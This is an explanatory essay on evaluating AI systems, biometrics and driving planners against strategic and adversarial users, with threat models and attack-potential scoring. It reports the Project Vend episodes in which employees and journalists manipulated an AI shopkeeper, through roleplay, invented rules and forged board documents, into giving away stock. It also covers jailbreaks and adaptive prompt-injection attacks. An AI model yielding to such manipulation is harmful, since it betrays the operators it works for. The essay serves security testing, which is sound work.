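# Testing AI systems against people who try to defeat them

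## What a test with cooperative people measures

Before release, developers test an AI system or a robot on people, or on data from people. Most of those people do what the tester asks, or have no stake in the outcome. After release, some of the people who encounter the system want something from it and change what they do once they see how it responds. The same system can have very different error rates in the two situations. The difference is easiest to see in biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice, because biometrics laboratories measure both error rates.

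The false accept rate is the share of false identity claims that a system wrongly accepts. *Information About Evaluations* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes how the Swiss Biometrics Center measures it. Volunteers first verify themselves on the device with their own faces or fingers. Software then compares each volunteer's enrolled record with everyone else's stored samples, and any matches are false accepts. The volunteers don't try to impersonate anyone, and the field calls them zero-effort impostors. AKIT, an Estonian glossary of information security, repeats the standard definition of a *zero-effort impostor attempt*, in which a person presents their own features as if to their own record, but the features are compared with another user's record.

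The laboratory separately tests presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the sensor a mask, a photograph or an artificial finger. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies login technology, caps false accepts at 0.01% and accepted attacks at 7% at the strictest of its four levels for biometric components. The two percentages count slightly different things, but a product could pass while accepting masks some 700 times as often as it accepts strangers. The false accept rate is a good measure of how often a system confuses two strangers, but a buyer would be wrong to read 0.01% as the chance that a thief gets in. The international standard for tests that measure this rate, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), excludes people "deliberately trying to subvert" the system from its scope.

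### Four ways of behaving towards a system

A cooperative test is an evaluation whose human participants are either cooperative people, who follow instructions, or indifferent people, who act without regard to how the system responds. A strategic person adapts their behaviour to the system's responses in order to get something, not necessarily with a hostile motive. An adversarial person is a strategic person whose aim conflicts with the system's purpose.

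| Field | Cooperative | Indifferent | Strategic, not hostile | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars and public robots | A hired pedestrian crosses on the tester's signal | A commuter crosses while reading a phone | A regular steps out early, having learned that the car always brakes | Somebody puts a bag over a stop sign |
| Biometrics | A volunteer faces the camera as instructed | A traveller walks through a gate without noticing the camera | An employee takes off her glasses because the gate keeps rejecting her | A thief holds a mask of the owner up to a stolen phone |
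| Content moderation | A paid writer produces sample posts to a brief | A user posts holiday pictures with no thought of the filter | A patient group respells a word that got its harmless posts removed | A spammer hides an advertisement inside an image |
| Language models | A tester types questions from a list | A user pastes in a memo and takes whatever summary comes back | A nurse rewords a dosage question after a refusal | A user disguises a request that the developer meant the model to refuse |

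The last entry is a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

### Ordinary risk and strategic risk

The formal difference comes down to one extra step. In the ordinary calculation, inputs x arrive from a fixed distribution D, each with a true answer y, and the system f returns a decision f(x). Ordinary risk is the expected error, which for right-or-wrong decisions is simply the probability of a wrong one:

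R(f) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y )

A test set is a sample from D, and the error on it estimates R(f). Nothing in the formula lets x depend on f. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, add that dependence by treating classification as a game in two moves. The designer publishes f. Each person then looks at f and decides whether to present some other input z in place of x, at a cost c(x, z) in money, effort or lost usefulness. The best response is the choice that leaves the person best off:

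Δ(x) = the z that maximises f(z) − c(x, z)

Strategic risk, in the notation of Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, slightly simplified here, is the expected error after everybody has made that choice:

S(f) = Pr( f(Δ(x)) ≠ y )

Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so going from rejected to accepted is worth 2. A rejected person changes their input only if they can reach some acceptable input for less than 2 in effort or money, and an accepted person changes nothing. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts success at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can buy more and leave them unread. This breaks no rule, but it makes the school's prediction less accurate.

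The true answer y stays the same throughout, because the child with the attic is no better prepared than before. This assumption sometimes fails. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) builds on the point that people who adapt may also change the outcome itself, as when a student studies for an entrance test, so a tester who counts every reaction as gaming will overstate the damage.

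### One hundred applicants

Suppose a lender scores 100 loan applicants on a scale from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone who scores 50 or above. Sixty of them would repay and forty would not. One applicant who would repay scores 47 and is rejected, and one who would not repay scores 52 and gets a loan. These are the only two errors among the 100 decisions, so the ordinary risk is 2%.

Now suppose the applicants learn the cut-off. Raising a score, say by moving money between accounts for a week, costs 0.35 per point on the scale above. Five points cost 1.75, which is less than the gain of 2, but six cost 2.10, so applicants will raise their scores by at most five points. Eight of the forty bad risks score between 45 and 49, and all eight move up to 50. The good applicant on 47 does the same, which removes one of the original errors. The other 31 bad risks score below 45 and don't move. The lender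 now makes nine errors, all of them bad loans. The overall error rate has risen from 2% to 9%, and the acceptance rate among people who would not repay has risen from 1 in 40 to 9 in 40. The classifier has not changed, and a rerun of the original test would still give an error rate of 2%.

The lender can respond by raising the bar by as much as people can move, here to 55. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that such a shift restores the original error rate exactly if the designer knows how each person will respond. In the example, the eight and the applicant on 47 can no longer reach the bar, the applicant on 52 still can, and the lender is back to two errors.

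Raising the bar makes things harder for honest users, the people who use the system as its makers intended. Suppose ten good applicants score between 50 and 54. They must now raise their scores to get loans they would previously have got without extra effort. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the bar rises from 50 to 52, and calls this extra effort the "cost of strategy". The applicants also have to know that the effort is needed. If they don't, the lender rejects all ten and makes twelve errors, more than it made with no defence. This is a realistic worry, since *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) considers it unlikely that people in practice play exact best responses.

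Hardt and colleagues ran a larger version on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much changing each of 15 features would hurt a spammer (removing a link loses business, while adding words does almost no harm) and computed how spammers would respond. A standard classifier did worse than one designed to account for gaming, even when they allowed only a little gaming and even when the second classifier relied on wrong estimates of the harm to spammers. The posts were real, but the spammers' responses were calculated, so the study is weak evidence of how actual spammers behave.

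### Why a low error rate sets no ceiling

Ordinary risk weights each failure by how often it occurs unprompted. Strategic risk weights it by how many people can and want to cause it. No general inequality connects the two. For example, a system might decide every input in D correctly but also accept one input that never occurs in D. Its ordinary risk is zero, but if every unqualified person can easily produce that input, its strategic risk equals the unqualified share of the population.

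Attackers find such inputs by searching. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports a deliberately simple case where neural networks learned to tell points on two concentric spheres apart. Even when the error rate on random points was below 1 in 10 million, most points had a misclassified point close by, and a search could find it. Simple searches also work on real images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew lines at random angles across pictures of handwritten digits. They needed a median of six queries to produce an error in a classifier hardened against small pixel changes. In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker keeps submitting ordinary, unaltered examples until the classifier gets one wrong.

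Someone who finds a failure can use it again, so an error that occurred once in ten thousand random trials may then occur on every attempt. They can also tell other people. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, and found plenty, posted by people who presumably had no special expertise in machine learning. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a partly dissenting passage that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. In his view, the factors that matter for security include whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat and whether several models share them.

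It would be a mistake to jump from here to the worst case as the number to report. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, define an adversary in a narrow technical sense, as an opponent who gains from any error whatever. Most real opponents are pickier. A seller wants a product to look more expensive and has no use for a mistake that makes it look cheap. To see how much this matters, they took an image classifier trained to withstand attack and gave every opponent the same power to alter images, varying only what the opponent wanted:

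- With no opponent, accuracy was 79.8%.
- When one particular wrong answer per class was of use to the opponent, it averaged 69.9%.
- With three useful wrong answers per class, it averaged 58.5%.
- When any error would do, it fell to 45.5%.

Motive alone accounts for the 24-point difference between the second figure and the last. Preparing for the worst opponent also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, where the same kind of classifier with ordinary training reached 93.1%. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the expected type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

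### Accident, exploitation and attack

A failure in the field does not show what caused it. Suppose a driverless car keeps stopping where it should not. A pedestrian may be wearing a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it, which is unusual but innocent. Commuters may have learned that stepping off the kerb halts the car, and do it every morning to save half a minute. Or somebody may have put up a fake sign to keep the car stuck there. The log entries for these three cases could look much alike.

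The T-shirt is a gap in D. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) notes that in many realistic settings the training distribution does not represent the data that a classifier meets after release. For innocent inputs, a broader sample fixes this, because the car's trouble with such shirts will not lead people to wear more of them. The number of commuters who exploit the car, however, depends on what they gain and how fast word spreads, and they will adjust when the developer changes the car. A tester who treats them as rare events and collects last month's examples will measure behaviour that may already have changed. For the fake sign, an average over the public is of very little use, since one determined person can pick the place and the moment. Calling all three "edge cases", or all three "attacks", leads to the wrong test for at least one of them.

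### Replayed attacks and attackers who adapt

Testers who do want to account for attackers often start with a static attack set, a fixed list of known attacks that they replay unchanged against each system. Such a list takes little effort to run and lets testers compare systems, and a system that fails on it has a real problem. A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacks were designed to defeat a different system. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model ultimately defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample from and train on. In the terms used above, a static attack set replaces D with a more hostile distribution and then measures ordinary risk again.

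An adaptive attacker studies the system's responses or design and changes the attack accordingly, which restores the missing step Δ(x). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined two defences that use extra instructions to protect language models from prompt injection. Static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

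An old rule in security engineering is to assume that such an attacker knows how the system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, a small secret that its owners can easily change, has to stay hidden. Claude Shannon later shortened Kerckhoffs's principle to "the enemy knows the system". Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to AI defences, so that a result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance.

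The rule also has practical reasons behind it. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Geary and Gouk find that hiding a fixed classifier can help while people act alone, but that the advantage disappears once people pool a small number of observations. They propose a system that announces a mixture of classifiers and draws one afresh for each decision. The draw works somewhat like a key, because people who know the mixture still cannot know the draw. In a toy example, this lowers strategic risk from 0.61 to 0.5, so most of the risk remains.

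Assuming a fully informed attacker gives a cautious estimate of how secure a system is, because a real attacker who starts with less information may succeed less often at first. A tester can reasonably measure that weaker attacker too, if they report the result with a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's aim, knowledge, access, skill, budget and number of attempts.

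## Finding the cooperative assumption in an existing test

Evaluation reports rarely state that the people in the test had no reason to work against the system. Readers have to infer this from the description of the method, and can usually do so by asking five questions. If the report doesn't answer one of them, it is safer to assume that the test was cooperative, since testers who make the effort to find opponents tend to mention it.

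### Who took part, and how did the tester find them?

It is a warning sign if the test subjects were volunteers, employees or a paid panel. People who would gain most from beating a system seldom sign up for a study of it, but after release they return to it more often than anyone else. A bank that tests a face check on 500 customers has sampled account holders and almost nobody who wants to get into somebody else's account. The error shows up later, when a small group of users unlike anyone in the test causes losses.

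Recruitment can also make a test harsher than ordinary use. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, lists seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Customers there probably know more than most people about manipulating a language model, but have less reason to want free snacks. It is therefore hard to say whether a test in those offices would be harsher or milder than use at a railway station.

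### What did the tester tell them and pay them for?

Participants who get a flat fee for finishing the session earn the same whether the system holds or fails. Asking them to "behave naturally" doesn't fix this, because they still gain nothing by defeating the system. A test with strategic people needs a reward that depends on the result, such as a bounty for getting past the system or the right to keep whatever they get out of it.

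What the participants knew also matters. If the tester kept the system's rule secret, performance after release may match the test at first and then get worse as people learn the rule, just as it did when the loan applicants learned the cut-off.

### Could they see the response and try again?

Attackers can't learn from earlier attempts if a test allows each person only one, or if it uses a static attack set or any other dataset older than the system. Repetition matters even without learning. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 140 attempts will succeed about 75% of the time. In real use, the sign to look for is a run of similar failed attempts from one person, followed by a success that the person then repeats.

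### Did anyone remove misbehaviour from the data?

The phrases "invalid trials", "non-compliant participants" and "outliers" are signs that a test assumes cooperation. Some removals are fair, since a participant who left halfway through gives the tester no information. But someone who covered the camera to see what would happen did what a strategic person does, and deleting that trial removes evidence of how the system handles such behavior.

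*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the robotaxi company Waymo's contest for simulated road users. Several entrants designed their software to avoid or discard simulated futures that contained collisions. Real traffic includes distracted drivers, so this leaves out some situations that a car will meet. Discarding collisions afterwards can also remove the ones that the tested car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is. Incidents then occur on the road that have no counterpart in the test records, and the developer is tempted to call them unforeseeable. An auditor should ask how many trials the tester removed, why, and what the result is with them included.

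### Which outcomes did the tester count?

nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that tests driving software in simulation, gives a scene a score of zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score combines progress, comfort and distance from danger. Its developers acknowledge in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that the metrics reward conservative driving. A car that gives way to everybody loses some progress under such a score, and it is also the car that pedestrians can most easily exploit. The assumption is present wherever a report counts the system's own mistakes and leaves out what other people gained from it. After release the safety figures may then hold steady while delays, refunds or complaints rise.

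### Traffic that cannot react

The cooperative assumption takes a technical form in driving simulation. Engineers record real traffic from a car with sensors, then have the software under test drive in that car's place through the same few seconds. In the simplest version, every other road user follows its recorded path whatever the tested car does. *NuPlan* (2021), the benchmark's original description, calls this the non-reactive closed-loop task. "Closed-loop" means that the software's decisions move the car, whereas an open-loop test only compares the software's intended path with a human driver's.

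If the tested car brakes where the human didn't, the recorded car behind drives into it, so replay can produce crashes that would never happen on a real road. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in simulation came from traffic that could not react. Montali and colleagues therefore warn that replayed road users look far more aggressive than real ones. But replayed road users also can't take advantage of the car. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb in the recording waits there in every run, even if the tested car would stop for anyone who leaned forward, so replay can miss exploitation that would happen on a real road.

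The usual remedy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets each simulated vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle in front and the difference in their speeds. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that IDM vehicles take no account of neighbouring lanes. They also leave large gaps and yield early, so a planner (the software that chooses the car's path) can score better by driving aggressively.

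To see how much this matters, they replaced IDM with SMART, a model trained on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next movement, which reassesses the scene every half second. The table gives scores out of 100 on nuPlan's standard validation scenes. The replay figures come from earlier publications and the others from their own runs.

| What steers the tested car | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic (IDM) | Learned traffic (SMART) |
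|---|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded path | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| IDM, the same simple formula | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, rules that compare candidate paths | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PlanTF, trained to imitate human drivers | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner, trained to imitate human drivers | 90 | 83 | 78 |

*MDG* (2025) reports almost the same pair for Diffusion Planner, 89.87 with replay and 82.80 with IDM. *CaRL* (2025) attributes this drop to training, because imitation planners learn from traffic that doesn't react and adapt poorly when it does. Not every drop is the planner's fault, though. The human in the top row drove well, but a fixed path fits badly into traffic that no longer moves as it did when the drive was recorded.

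Scores changed most in lane changes through dense traffic, where the planner DTPP's score fell from 73 with IDM to 24 with SMART, and two other planners' scores fell from 61 to 0. Only ten scenes were of this kind, and in many of them a safe lane change was nearly impossible, so these scores are weak evidence of how the planners would rank on a real road.

Replacing IDM with learned vehicles does not guarantee the right answer. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also made this change, but its results were partly the opposite of Hagedorn's. On a set of hard scenes that both groups used, Diffusion Planner rose from 68.83 to 75.70 in *nuPlan-R* and fell from 68 to 63 in Hagedorn's test. PDM-Closed fell in both, but in *nuPlan-R* it fell far enough (75.19 to 67.33) to drop behind Diffusion Planner. One likely reason for the difference is that *nuPlan-R* lets only the vehicles that interact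 most with the tested car react, while the rest follow the recording. The human driver's recorded path scores 85.85 in *nuPlan-R* and 64 in Hagedorn's test, which suggests that the traffic in *nuPlan-R* stays much closer to the recording. An auditor who reads "reactive traffic" in a report therefore still has to ask which vehicles react, and to what.

Waymo's contest scores simulated road users by how well their behaviour matches recorded driving. On the 2024 version, IDM scored 0.62 and SMART 0.76. Waymo changed the metrics in 2025, according to its *Sim Agents* page, so scores from different years are not comparable. Entrants control both the tested car and everything around it, so their software can coordinate them to avoid a crash that an independent car would have caused.

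Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, removed that advantage. They collected 2,636 scenes in which the tested car departs from the recording in a way that should force others to respond. With replayed traffic, 83.46% of the scenes contained a collision, a figure that reflects how they chose the scenes and is no estimate for ordinary driving. They then counted the vehicles per scene that hit the tested car through their own fault:

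- For SMART, winner of Waymo's 2024 contest, the count was 0.0125 when the model controlled everything and 0.1419 when it did not control the tested car.
- For TrajTok, the 2025 winner, it rose from 0.0099 to 0.1407.
- Replayed traffic caused 0.98 such collisions per scene.

The learned models are a clear improvement on replay, but a high realism score hid an eleven- to fourteenfold increase in collisions.

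None of these simulated road users is strategic in the sense used here. They react to the car's position by copying recorded drivers, and only for the eight or fifteen seconds that a scene lasts. No vehicle retains from one scene to the next the information that this car always brakes, and none gains anything by exploiting it. A good score in learned traffic is useful evidence that a planner can cope with people who respond to it, but it doesn't show how the planner would cope with a commuter who has learned that the car will brake and steps off the kerb in front of it every morning.

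### Auditing an AI shopkeeper

Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, shows what happens when the people in a test do have something to gain. It grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes the first phase with real customers, in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

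The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. They could see its answers, try again as often as they liked and keep what they got. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, so it would have done well on a safety evaluation that counted only such requests. But customers talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

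For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once. They moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records, research prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Anthropic's December report on this phase of *Project Vend* (2025) shows that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

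After Seymour, the chief executive agent, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The business loses the full price on a refund or credit and only part of it on a discount, so anyone who counted only discounts would have overestimated the improvement. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

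Employees still got the two agents to accept a good deal that they should have questioned. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this and announced that Mihir was chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law.

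The customers' behaviour had also changed by then. Anthropic writes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals and that attempts to break the system had slowed. Part of the drop in discounts may therefore be due to boredom, since the accounts would look the same if the system's defences had improved. The company sensibly found new opponents in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal.

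Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, a Journal article that To Vima republished in full, describes the three weeks that followed. The newsroom began with the first version of Claudius, which kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Over several hours and more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and every price went to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

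After a week the newsroom switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. For a while it turned down price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages returned with forged documents, which described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement". They also recorded a board vote to suspend Seymour's powers of approval and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, Seymour accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

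These episodes show that determined customers could defeat both versions, and forged board papers are now an obvious addition to tests of any agent that handles money. They don't provide a failure rate, because the newsroom ran each version only once. They also can't show whether the second version was more secure than the first, because the journalists had a week's practice before they met it and there was no control group of comparable customers using the old version at the same time. No one can credit the office shop's recovery to a particular change, because the models, tools, procedures and customers' enthusiasm all changed together, and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout.

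Even the dollar figure is hard to interpret. The newsroom machine had no sensors or locks and relied on an honour system, so its losses could include goods that people took without paying. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its ordinary users get.

To compare the two versions properly, a tester would run several machines with each version at the same time, assign customers to machines at random, and let everyone keep what they won. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a revised simulation that runs each model five times, which supplies some of the missing repetition. It also adds adversarial suppliers, following lessons from real deployments. Those suppliers are simulated too, so how hard they push depends on what the designers thought to include.

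## Describing the people the system will face

The journalists who talked the Wall Street Journal's vending machine into giving away its stock had hours to spare, no limit on messages and nothing to lose if it refused. Anyone who had written this down beforehand would have known to test long conversations with people who lose nothing by failing. A threat model records eight such facts about an attacker: aim, knowledge, access, skill, money, time, number of attempts, and what the person risks if caught.

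### What each entry changes in the test

The description of a person's aim should state what they want from the whole system, because a mistake by the AI component may not help them. Gilmer and colleagues consider a driver who alters a number plate slightly so that a traffic camera misreads it. The misreading only leads to a human review, and the reviewer can read the plate. A test that counted misread plates would therefore not measure whether drivers get what they want.

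An attacker's aim also determines what they have to preserve. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily, since viewers will put up with that to watch for free. Someone who posts an intimate picture to humiliate a particular person needs that person to stay recognisable. A troll who wants any forbidden picture on the site can start from whichever one is most likely to get through. If the tester assigns each participant one picture to get past the filter, the result will understate what trolls can do.

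An attacker's knowledge ranges from what the manufacturer publishes to the inner workings of the defence. Access covers both the target itself and any copy the attacker can practise on first. Somebody who can buy the same model of phone can practise many times at home before trying the attack on the stolen one. Biometric iTC, a technical group that adapts general security rules to biometrics, rates the two kinds of access separately. It also rates how hard it is to obtain the victim's features. An attacker can copy a face from the internet without meeting its owner, but a detailed 3D scan requires the owner's full cooperation.

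The skill of the expected attackers determines whom the tester should hire. In the Biometric iTC's scheme, a proficient attacker can adapt a published attack, while an expert can invent a new one.

An attacker may have little money but plenty of time, or plenty of both but few attempts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. Which team would be more dangerous in practice depends on whether the detector limits queries or the attacker is in a hurry.

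Some attempts also set the attacker back more than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a plain count of queries is misleading, because an input that the system flags as bad sets off further checks. A social network might even ban a user at the first forbidden upload. The threat model should therefore give both the total number of attempts and the number of flagged attempts a person can make.

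The last entry, what the person risks, strongly affects the number of attempts. A traveller who shows a false face at a border gate may go to prison, so they will practise elsewhere and try once. A thirteen-year-old who fails an age check sees a message and tries again. A test that gives each participant ten attempts would therefore suit the teenager but not the traveller.

### Six kinds of opponent

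| Opponent | What they want | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | A small gain, again and again | Repeated visits over days or weeks, and a count of what each person gained |
| Prankster | A funny or embarrassing failure of any kind | No fixed target, a record of every kind of failure, and freedom to swap tricks |
| Protester | To stop the system or embarrass its owner in public | A measure of how long service is down, with no credit for penalties as a deterrent |
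| Evader | To escape detection or a rule | A count of missed detections among people who are free to choose how they hide |
| Fraudster | Money or access that belongs to somebody else | A reward for each success, and a comparison of the takings with the cost |
| Organised group | Fraud or evasion on a large scale | Pooled attempts and shared notes, and a check whether other members can repeat a success |

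Stopping evaders and stopping fraudsters can require opposite defences. Gilmer and colleagues describe a site where cameras look for banned people. A banned person tries to avoid matching anyone on the list, while an impostor at a staff entrance tries to match a staff member. Requiring a closer match before the software reports one makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. The average of the two success rates could therefore stay the same while one of the threats grew much worse.

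Attackers may also work in groups. In the same example, several banned people want to get any one of their number inside, so the site fails if one disguise works. In *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess calculate how many attempts attackers would need without disguises. If a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts 0.05% of strangers, one attacker would have to try to impersonate 5,990 people, or 5,990 attackers would have to try to impersonate one person, for a 95% chance of at least one success. They consider this risk tolerable where each attempt also requires a stolen smart card. It would be harder to accept in a remote service where a gang could try thousands of accounts.

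### Scoring the effort an attack takes

The Common Criteria, an international set of rules for certifying the security of computer products, combine several of these entries into a number called attack potential, which is roughly the minimum effort needed to develop and carry out an attack. An evaluator gives each attack points for five factors and adds them up. To earn a given level of resistance, a product has to withstand every attack that scores at or below that level.

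Strictly, the score applies to an attack rather than a person, but for planning, a tester can score the most effort that each likely opponent would put in. Suppose a hospital pharmacy's door has a fingerprint reader with liveness detection, which checks that the finger is alive. One likely opponent is a pharmacist who is often late and lets a colleague make a mould of her finger so that he can clock in for her. Another is a gang that wants the drugs and has found somebody who knows how the liveness detection works.

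| Factor | Points available | Colleague | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
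| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | Basic 0–9, Enhanced-Basic 10–13, Moderate 14–19, High 20–24, Beyond High 25 or more | 5, Basic | 22, High |

The colleague's points are the ones that *An Evaluation of Presentation Attack Detection of Fingerprint Biometric Systems* (Goicoechea-Telleria, Fernandez-Saavedra and colleagues, 2016) gave to a fake finger made of Play-Doh. The gang's points are Henniger and colleagues' estimate for defeating liveness detection.

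The threat from the colleague justifies a few days of testing, in which people without special training copy willing volunteers' fingerprints in several common materials. To represent the gang, the hospital would have to give specialists the design documents, about a month, and fingerprints taken without the owners' help. This second test is worth paying for if the door protects opioids, but not if it protects only bandages.

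Evaluators should run the cheap test first in either case. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) advises them to score every useful route to the same goal and keep the lowest score, since attackers take the easiest path. The gang could bribe the pharmacist for a mould. If the reader accepts Play-Doh, it fails even the Basic level, however well it does against the specialists.

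Henniger and colleagues score an attack with several steps by its hardest step. They give 14 points to lifting a usable print from a surface, 8 to making the fake and 22 to getting past liveness detection, so the whole attack scores 22, or 14 on a reader without effective liveness detection. This rule is rough, since three steps take longer than one. They also warn that liveness detection may offer little protection against insiders and recommend further study of whether it works as well as they assumed.

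A single total score can mislead when one person develops an attack and others copy it. Tekampe and colleagues describe a "golden fake", a recipe that may take a long time to find but then defeats a particular scanner almost every time. A system could detect 99% of all fakes and still be easy to break. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft standard on attackers who feed the software false images or video in place of the camera's picture, awards points separately for discovery and exploitation. An expert who needs between 7 and 25 working days to discover an attack adds 11 points for time and skill, while a layperson who repeats it in under an hour adds none. Scores should be quoted with their scale because the draft also uses different bands, and 22 points is High in the table above but only Enhanced Basic in the draft.

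The score roughly indicates who could mount an attack, but not how often it would work. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues gave all ten of their fake-finger materials 5 or 6 points, but fresh Play-Doh produced a match in 27% of presentations to an optical sensor and in 3% on each of three other sensors. The researchers found attack potential hard to measure and wanted more specific rules. The table also has no row for motive or the risk of punishment, so a score can't replace the rest of the threat model.

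### How strong an opponent to assume

Researchers disagree about whether to test against the attackers a system will probably meet or against the strongest attacker they can devise.

Those who want to test against the strongest attacker can point to many defences that passed a weaker test and then failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got round seven of the nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Those seven interfered with gradients, which attackers calculate to find the small change to an input that will do most to cause an error. This stopped standard attacks from working, but the errors were still there to find. Gilmer and colleagues, who are critical of much research in this field, count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

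A system that survives a strong attacker should also survive a weak one, because the strong attacker can do whatever the weak one can. Surviving the weak attacker doesn't show that the system would survive the strong one. Gilmer and colleagues use this reasoning to give auditors a check. If a report shows a system doing better against a more powerful attacker, the attack probably got stuck and the evaluation is incomplete. It also takes only one strong attacker to develop a method that other people can copy.

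The other side replies that the "strongest" attacker in research papers is often strong only under artificial rules. Most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assume that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible and found no compelling example. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The hardened digit classifier that they had fooled with random lines also failed completely when they altered only the background of the pictures. A worst-case test can therefore miss a simple attack, and a system that withstands the strong attacker is certain to withstand the weak one only if the strong attacker may do everything that the weak one may.

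Apruzzese and colleagues add evidence from working systems that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the others they looked at used decades-old tricks. They also describe Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. These defences do not respond instantly, so an attacker learns little from each attempt.

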